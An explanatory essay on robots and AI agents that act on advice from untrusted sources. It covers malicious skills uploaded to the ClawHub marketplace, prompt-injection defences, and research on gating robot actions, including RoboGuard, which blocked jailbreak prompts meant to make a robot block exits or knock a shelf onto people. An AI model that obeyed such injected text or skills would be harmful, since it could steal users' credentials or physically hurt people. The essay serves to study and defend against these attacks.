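Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, writes that Bitdefender judged about 17% of the skills it analysed to be malicious, and that Trend Micro separately confirmed skills that spread Atomic Stealer. *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, a later article from VPN Central, attributes 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677. VPN Central is repeating other people's research, and its count probably covers a different set of skills from the earlier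 count of 341, so some of the increase may not be real. The article also mentions thousands of downloads, but not every download leads to a theft.

At Koi's rate, someone who picked five skills at random would have a 47% chance of getting at least one malicious one. Gambit, the robot that built pictures from blocks, could look through a hundred strangers' designs and reject the bad ones without much trouble, but a malicious skill can do its damage the first time it runs.

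ClawHub had done little to keep the attackers out. VPN Central reports that anyone could publish on ClawHub with an account more than a week old on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Secure Blink's *open claw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills*, the first malicious uploads appeared on January 27–29, and OpenClaw's creator responded to the audit within days by letting users report suspicious skills. Reporting helps later users once somebody has noticed a problem, but it does less for the first victims, especially if the skill steals passwords quietly.

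A malicious skill for a robot could cause physical harm, and a person can't undo a burn the way they can change a stolen password. The attack might reach fewer machines, because a movement written for one gripper may not work on another. That protection is weakening, since the 2025 DeepMind report describes robots performing tasks that only a different kind of robot had trained on. The skill might also be harder to detect. Atomic Stealer is a known program that security software can look for, whereas a skill that opens a pressure cooker too early could consist entirely of ordinary arm movements that would be harmless on a cold pot.

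### Limiting what found advice can do

Designers can try to make the robot treat retrieved text as data, so that only the owner can set its goals. One strict way is to have a separate program read the page and pass on only answers from a fixed list. For the recycling task, the list would be "compost", "recycling" and "trash". A hostile page could still make the robot put a can in the wrong bin, but it couldn't make the robot open the back door, because that isn't on the list.

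A fixed list of allowed answers works less well for a how-to page, because the robot consults the page when it doesn't know the steps, and nobody can list all the useful answers beforehand. A designer can instead let the reading program pass on free text labeled as untrusted, but then the planner has to treat it that way. A language model that usually does so may still fail on a page written to make it fail.

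The robot can also record where each piece of advice came from. It could then give the manufacturer's page more weight than an anonymous comment, and count three pages that copied the same paragraph as one source. If a plan goes wrong, the owner can trace the bad step and stop using its source. But knowing where advice came from doesn't establish that it is true, and a reputable site may carry text from strangers. The record is also easy to lose. In DeepMind's system, the planner sends the arm-moving model instructions in ordinary language, and "put the can in the blue bin" reads the same whether the idea came from the owner, the town or an advertisement. A designer would have to keep the origin attached to each step.

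Limiting permissions reduces the damage when the other defences fail. Unit 42 explains that OpenClaw did not isolate skills from the agent's own authority, so an installed skill had complete control over the agent's identity. On a robot set up the same way, a skill for folding towels could use the stove. A safer robot would give the towel skill access only to the arms and the laundry basket. In DeepMind's suitcase-packing example, a small restriction of this kind lets the planner look at the owner's travel itinerary only with the owner's consent.

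Permissions can't help when a skill requires the dangerous action. A skill for opening pressure cookers must be able to turn the lid, and a simple permission to turn it covers both hot and cold pots. The owner may also stop reading permission requests if there are too many. Limits on force or speed don't depend on the owner's attention. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card*, for a 2025 model that runs on the robot itself, lists attempts to get around the safety features as a risk. It recommends separate low-level controllers to prevent collisions and regulate force. Such a controller doesn't process web pages, so text on a page can't change its limits, but it would still allow a gentle turn of the lid while the pot is hot.

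Finally, a library can review skills before anyone installs them. If ClawHub had used a scanner that caught 95% of malicious skills and wrongly rejected 2% of honest ones, about 17 of the 341 malicious skills would have passed, along with 2,466 honest ones. About 50 honest skills would have been rejected. The chance of getting at least one malicious skill in five random picks would have fallen from 47% to about 3%.

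An attacker can respond to review by uploading more packages. If each package had an independent 5% chance of passing, the account with 677 packages would have got about 34 through. The library could limit how much a new account may upload, but an attacker can open more accounts. The library also has to review every update, because otherwise an author could publish an honest skill and later replace it with a malicious one. For robot skills, a reviewer would have to judge what the movements do to a real pot in a real kitchen, which is hard to tell from the code.

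## Checking a suggestion before the robot moves

A robot can still be wrong after it has asked strangers for advice and decided whom to believe. Before it acts, it can consider how bad a mistake would be and check the suggestion in a way that doesn't rely on the advisers.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a program that reads an instruction and a description of the scene, then has a robot controlled by a language model execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse. Derner built and tested the program for instructions from a robot's users and did not test it on suggestions from strangers.

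### What each mistake costs

CATWAY sorts instructions into four conditions. A clear instruction is feasible, permitted and has one reasonable reading. An ambiguous one has several readings that lead to different actions, such as "Put a bolt in tray 1" in a workshop with three kinds of bolt. An infeasible one needs an object, place or ability that the robot lacks. An unsafe one breaks a safety rule or comes from somebody who isn't entitled to give it.

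The robot can't be certain which condition applies, so CATWAY gives each a probability and picks the action with the lowest expected cost:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The costs express a preference, and a robot's operator can change them.

Suppose a stranger suggests turning the lid of the pressure cooker to the left. The robot gives the suggestion an 80% chance of being clear, 10% of being ambiguous, 2% of being infeasible and 8% of being unsafe. (These probabilities are invented.) The expected costs are

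- execute: 0.10 × 5 + 0.02 × 3 + 0.08 × 20 = 2.16
- ask: 0.80 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 2 = 0.98
- refuse: 0.80 × 4 + 0.10 × 3 = 3.50

so the robot asks. The suggestion is ten times as likely to be clear as unsafe, but the small chance that it is unsafe accounts for 1.60 of the 2.16. If the probabilities were 97%, 2%, 0% and 1%, executing would cost 0.30, asking 0.99 and refusing 3.94, and the robot would execute.

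Derner's definitions need some adjustment for strangers. He counts an instruction from an unauthorised person as unsafe, so a robot that applied this literally would refuse every stranger's suggestion. The owner can authorise the goal of opening the pot, and the robot can treat the suggestion as one possible way to reach it. A clear suggestion may also rest on a false claim, such as "the pressure has gone", and the robot should count it as unsafe if acting on that claim would do harm. When CATWAY asks a question, the user who gave the instruction explains what they meant. A stranger who lied would repeat the lie, so the robot should ask somebody else or look at the pot again.

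The same reasoning gives a general rule for a robot that can only act or do nothing. Let p be the probability that the advice is good, B the benefit of acting on good advice and H the harm of acting on bad advice. Acting is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means

p > H / (H + B)

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the robot must be more than 99% sure. The benefit includes any harm the action prevents. If a pan of oil is about to catch fire, and a fire would be as bad as the worst result of following the advice, the threshold falls to about 50%.

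When a robot can ask about an instruction, it should be more confident that the instruction is clear before executing it. Suppose an instruction is either clear or unsafe. In Derner's table, executing an unsafe instruction is 20 points worse than refusing it, and executing a clear one is 4 points better. A robot that can only execute or refuse should therefore execute when the probability that the instruction is clear is above 20/24, or 83%. Executing is 18 points worse than asking if the instruction is unsafe and only 1 point better if it is clear, so a robot that can also ask should execute only above 18/19, or 95%.

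### Where the probabilities come from

The rule is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses, so they should be calibrated. This means that of the instructions the robot considers 90% likely to be clear, about 90% are clear.

CATWAY prompts the language model ten times to choose which of the four conditions applies, and once to score ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. Logistic regression, a statistical model fitted here to 432 labelled household instructions, then converts the answers and scores into a probability for each condition.

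The scores matter because the ten votes were unanimous on 74% to 98% of those instructions, depending on the language model. A unanimous vote doesn't mean certainty, so a simpler version that used only the votes added a small number, v, to the count for each condition. After ten votes for "clear", the probability of "clear" is (10 + v)/(10 + 4v), and each other condition gets v/(10 + 4v). Under the cost table, the robot executes if the probability of "clear" exceeds 5 times that of "ambiguous" plus 2 times that of "infeasible" plus 18 times that of "unsafe". This requires 10 + v > 25v, so v must be below 5/12, or about 0.42. In two of the six setups that Derner tested, the fitted values of v were 0.45 and 0.56, so the votes-only version never executed a clear instruction in any test.

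The six setups were three small language models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4), each run with and without a short reasoning step. Derner fitted everything on household instructions, then tested it on more household instructions, instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot, and a smart-home benchmark by other researchers. The table gives the average cost per instruction.

| Method | Household | Factory and delivery | Smart home | Unsafe instructions executed, in 852 decisions |
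|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Votes only | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Model chooses the action | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Model chooses after seeing the cost table | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 4 |
| Model writes a plan, with no gate | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 3 |

CATWAY performed significantly better than the bottom three methods in all 18 household comparisons, but in only about half of the others. Outside the household set, another rule based on the ten votes did about as well. CATWAY needs eleven answers from the language model for every decision. It is also cautious, and executed 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% when the model chose the action directly. Derner defined the candidate versions of CATWAY, and the rule for choosing among them, after he saw test results. The tests were entirely in text, and no robot or simulator carried out the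 plans.

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the models. But a program that executes 2.1% of unsafe instructions would still have about a 5% chance of executing none of 142. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1%, one needs about 300 independent trials without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%. A robot that used a pressure cooker once a week would take almost six years to complete that many. The trials also have to resemble the dangerous case, so 300 trials with a cold cooker wouldn't show that the robot is safe with a hot one. A short record, whether the robot's or an adviser's, can't justify a dangerous action by itself.

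### Checks that need no movement

The robot therefore needs evidence about this particular suggestion, and it makes sense to start with the easiest checks. The robot can often tell whether it is able to carry out the suggestion by comparing a few numbers, such as the weight of the pot and the most its arm can lift. Gambit ruled out difficult block designs in much the same way.

Such a check catches little else. Derner tested the ungated agent with an added checker that looked for violations of numerical safety limits and for skills or places that didn't exist. The agent executed three unsafe instructions with the checker and three without it.

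Next, the robot can compare the plan with fixed safety rules. For *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) built RoboGuard, a filter that works in three steps:

1. A designer writes general rules. The experiments used three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. A language model that never sees the user's messages applies the rules to the robot's current map. If there is a person in one region, for example, it may forbid the robot to drive there.
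3. A conventional program checks the plan against these constraints and replaces any plan that breaks them.

The researchers attacked a robot's planner with prompts designed to make it misbehave, for example by blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto somebody. In simulation, the strongest prepared attack succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. Attackers who could see the filter's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks. On a physical wheeled robot it stopped all 35 harmful requests, though a filter that lets through 8% of such requests would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of stopping all 35.

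The attacks that got through exploited missing or wrong constraints. In some experiments, RoboGuard had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. It also had trouble with complex constraints, such as ones about the order of events. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always obeys the constraints, but not that the language model wrote the right ones.

The filter also has to keep working while the robot moves. In one case, an attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot start exploring, then added a constraint once the robot had seen someone.

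RoboGuard should work equally well on a stranger's suggestion, because it checks the plan regardless of its source. But it depends on an accurate map. Suppose the robot has a rule against opening pressurised pots, and a stranger says that the pressure has gone. If the robot records this as a fact about the pot, RoboGuard will let it open the lid. The robot should record only what it has observed, and mark the pressure as unknown until it has seen the pin. Even with a perfect filter, the robot would still need the permission limits that protect it from text it finds online.

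### Rehearsing the action in simulation

A plan that obeys every rule can still fail if the gripper slips. In *Objectives as Policies*, Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested plans in a simulated copy of the robot's surroundings before running them on a physical arm. Software built the copy from camera images. A language model then wrote a program that set goals for each stage of the task and conditions for moving on to the next. If the program failed in simulation, the model revised it using measurements from the attempt.

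The simulation caught mistakes in the programs. In one run, the arm was supposed to put a blackboard eraser on a box, but in the last stage the program still rewarded it for holding the eraser, so the arm never let go. The model fixed this after receiving the result. Across four tasks, 26 of 40 programs succeeded in simulation on the first attempt, and 39 succeeded within five revisions.

Lu and colleagues then took 20 programs that had succeeded in simulation and ran each twice on the physical arm, with the objects in slightly different places. The arm succeeded in 32 of 40 runs. Most of the failures in three of the four tasks came from poor grasps. The researchers suspect that the simulation used the wrong friction, which a model had estimated from the objects' appearance. For example, a grip on a 3D-printed cup that was stable in simulation slipped on the real arm. The simulation also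 treated every object as rigid, while real objects give a little when squeezed.

Simulation is more trustworthy for some robots than for others. *RESET* (2026) reports recreating the starting layout of each real trial in simulation and running the same program there. The outcomes matched in 95% of trials on one two-armed robot and in 90% on another. The 90% is the stronger evidence, because the first robot succeeded so often in reality and in simulation that about 89% of the outcomes would have matched even if they had been unrelated. For the second robot, that figure is about 66%. On a humanoid, the programs succeeded in 84% of simulated trials but only 33% of real ones.

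A robot can choose the right plan and still fail to carry it out. *Verify2Act* (2026) describes a system that used a learned simulation to compare plans for moving blocks. This raised the share of correct plans from 93.3% to 100%, but the physical robot completed only 83.3% of its tasks, in a modest number of trials.

For the pressure cooker, the simulation requires a value for the pressure, which is what the robot is trying to find out. If the robot uses the stranger's value, the simulation will show a safe opening whether or not the stranger is right. The robot can instead simulate the action twice, once with pressure and once without. This will show that the suggestion is dangerous in one of the cases, but not which case is real.

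### A small trial, and the owner's approval

A small, reversible trial can reveal some errors that a simulation misses. If a stranger recommends carrying the pot by its side handles, the robot can lift it a centimetre above the counter and hold it there. If the grip slips, the pot falls one centimetre instead of one metre.

The robot also has to be able to return to an earlier stage. The controller in Lu and colleagues' system could not do this, even if that stage's result had been undone. A robot with this limitation might detect that its grip was slipping and still carry on towards the sink.

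A person or a program has to judge whether the trial worked. *Guardian* (2025) presents a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to check a robot's plans and the steps it has completed. With this checker, a simulated robot's success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 45% to 54%. But a general model without special training on robot failures was poor at distinguishing success from failure, and on tasks that were going normally, it made a physical robot perform worse than it did with no checker.

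Passing several checks is stronger evidence than passing one if the checks don't share a weakness. Suppose a suggestion has an 80% chance of being good, and a simulation passes 95% of good suggestions and 20% of bad ones. If the suggestion passes, its chance of being good rises to 95%. Passing a small trial with the same error rates would then raise it to 98.9%. But if the simulation and the trial both depend on the same false belief about the pot, the figure stays at 95%.

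The robot asks the owner last because answering takes their time and attention. It should tell them what it proposes to do, where the idea came from, what it has checked and what could still go wrong. The owner can then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable in their kitchen. Their approval doesn't make a false claim about the pressure true, so the robot should require it in addition to following the safety rules.

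Derner's experiments included a scripted user who replied, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead," whenever the robot asked about an unsafe instruction. CATWAY still executed none of these instructions. A version that used two answers from the language model instead of eleven executed one after the confirmation.

Listing the owner's priorities in the robot's prompt is a poor substitute for asking the owner. In *ROBOT VALUES*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) showed ten vision-language models computer-generated pictures of household situations and had them choose the robot's next action. In one situation, the robot could clean up a spill in the hallway or comfort a woman who was crying there. The models tended to put safety and people's routines ahead of privacy. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with their usual preference, the models chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average. A robot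 whose owner had written "privacy comes first" might often fail to follow that instruction.

### When a mistake can't be undone

Adding up expected losses makes sense if the robot can make up for a mistake later. For irreparable harm, Plaut and colleagues instead multiply together each decision's chance of avoiding catastrophe, which gives the probability of never having one. A robot that is 99.9% safe at each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without a catastrophe.

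A robot in this position must in general keep asking its mentor, or it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many types, where knowing the safe action for one type doesn't help the robot identify the safe action for another. A robot that asks less and less often never asks about most types, so it has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

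The more hopeful result, in which the robot gradually stops asking and still becomes almost as safe as its mentor, depends on certain assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy.
- An action that the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.
- The robot knows a family of policies that includes the mentor's, and the family is simple enough to learn from.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to robots that also have to do a task well. The number of questions such a robot asks over T decisions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a robot making a million decisions would ask about 32,000 times if n is 1 and about 530,000 times if n is 10. According to the paper, the method isn't ready for practical use.

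An anonymous crowd is a poor mentor because it has no fixed policy: different people answer each time, and an honest account can start lying. The crowd also doesn't have to answer, and a robot that gets no reply can't safely guess.

Even a crowd with a fixed policy might not be safe enough. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, but the majority of five advisers in the first voting example was right only about 84% of the time. A robot that followed such majorities on 20 decisions would have about a 3% chance of avoiding catastrophe if every wrong decision caused one.

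The assumption about similar situations is hard to satisfy even with a good mentor. Two photographs of a pressure cooker can be almost identical but call for opposite actions because the pin is up in one and down in the other. A robot that compared the photographs as a whole might apply an earlier "yes" to a pot that is still under pressure. The follow-up paper's method requires a perfect measure of similarity, which the paper compares to perfectly detecting unfamiliar situations, an unsolved problem.

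A robot can still collect ideas from a crowd if a trusted person who knows pressure cookers, such as the owner or a technician from the manufacturer, decides which of them to use. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no sufficiently safe mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. For this robot, that means turning off the heat and leaving the lid alone while the pot cools.
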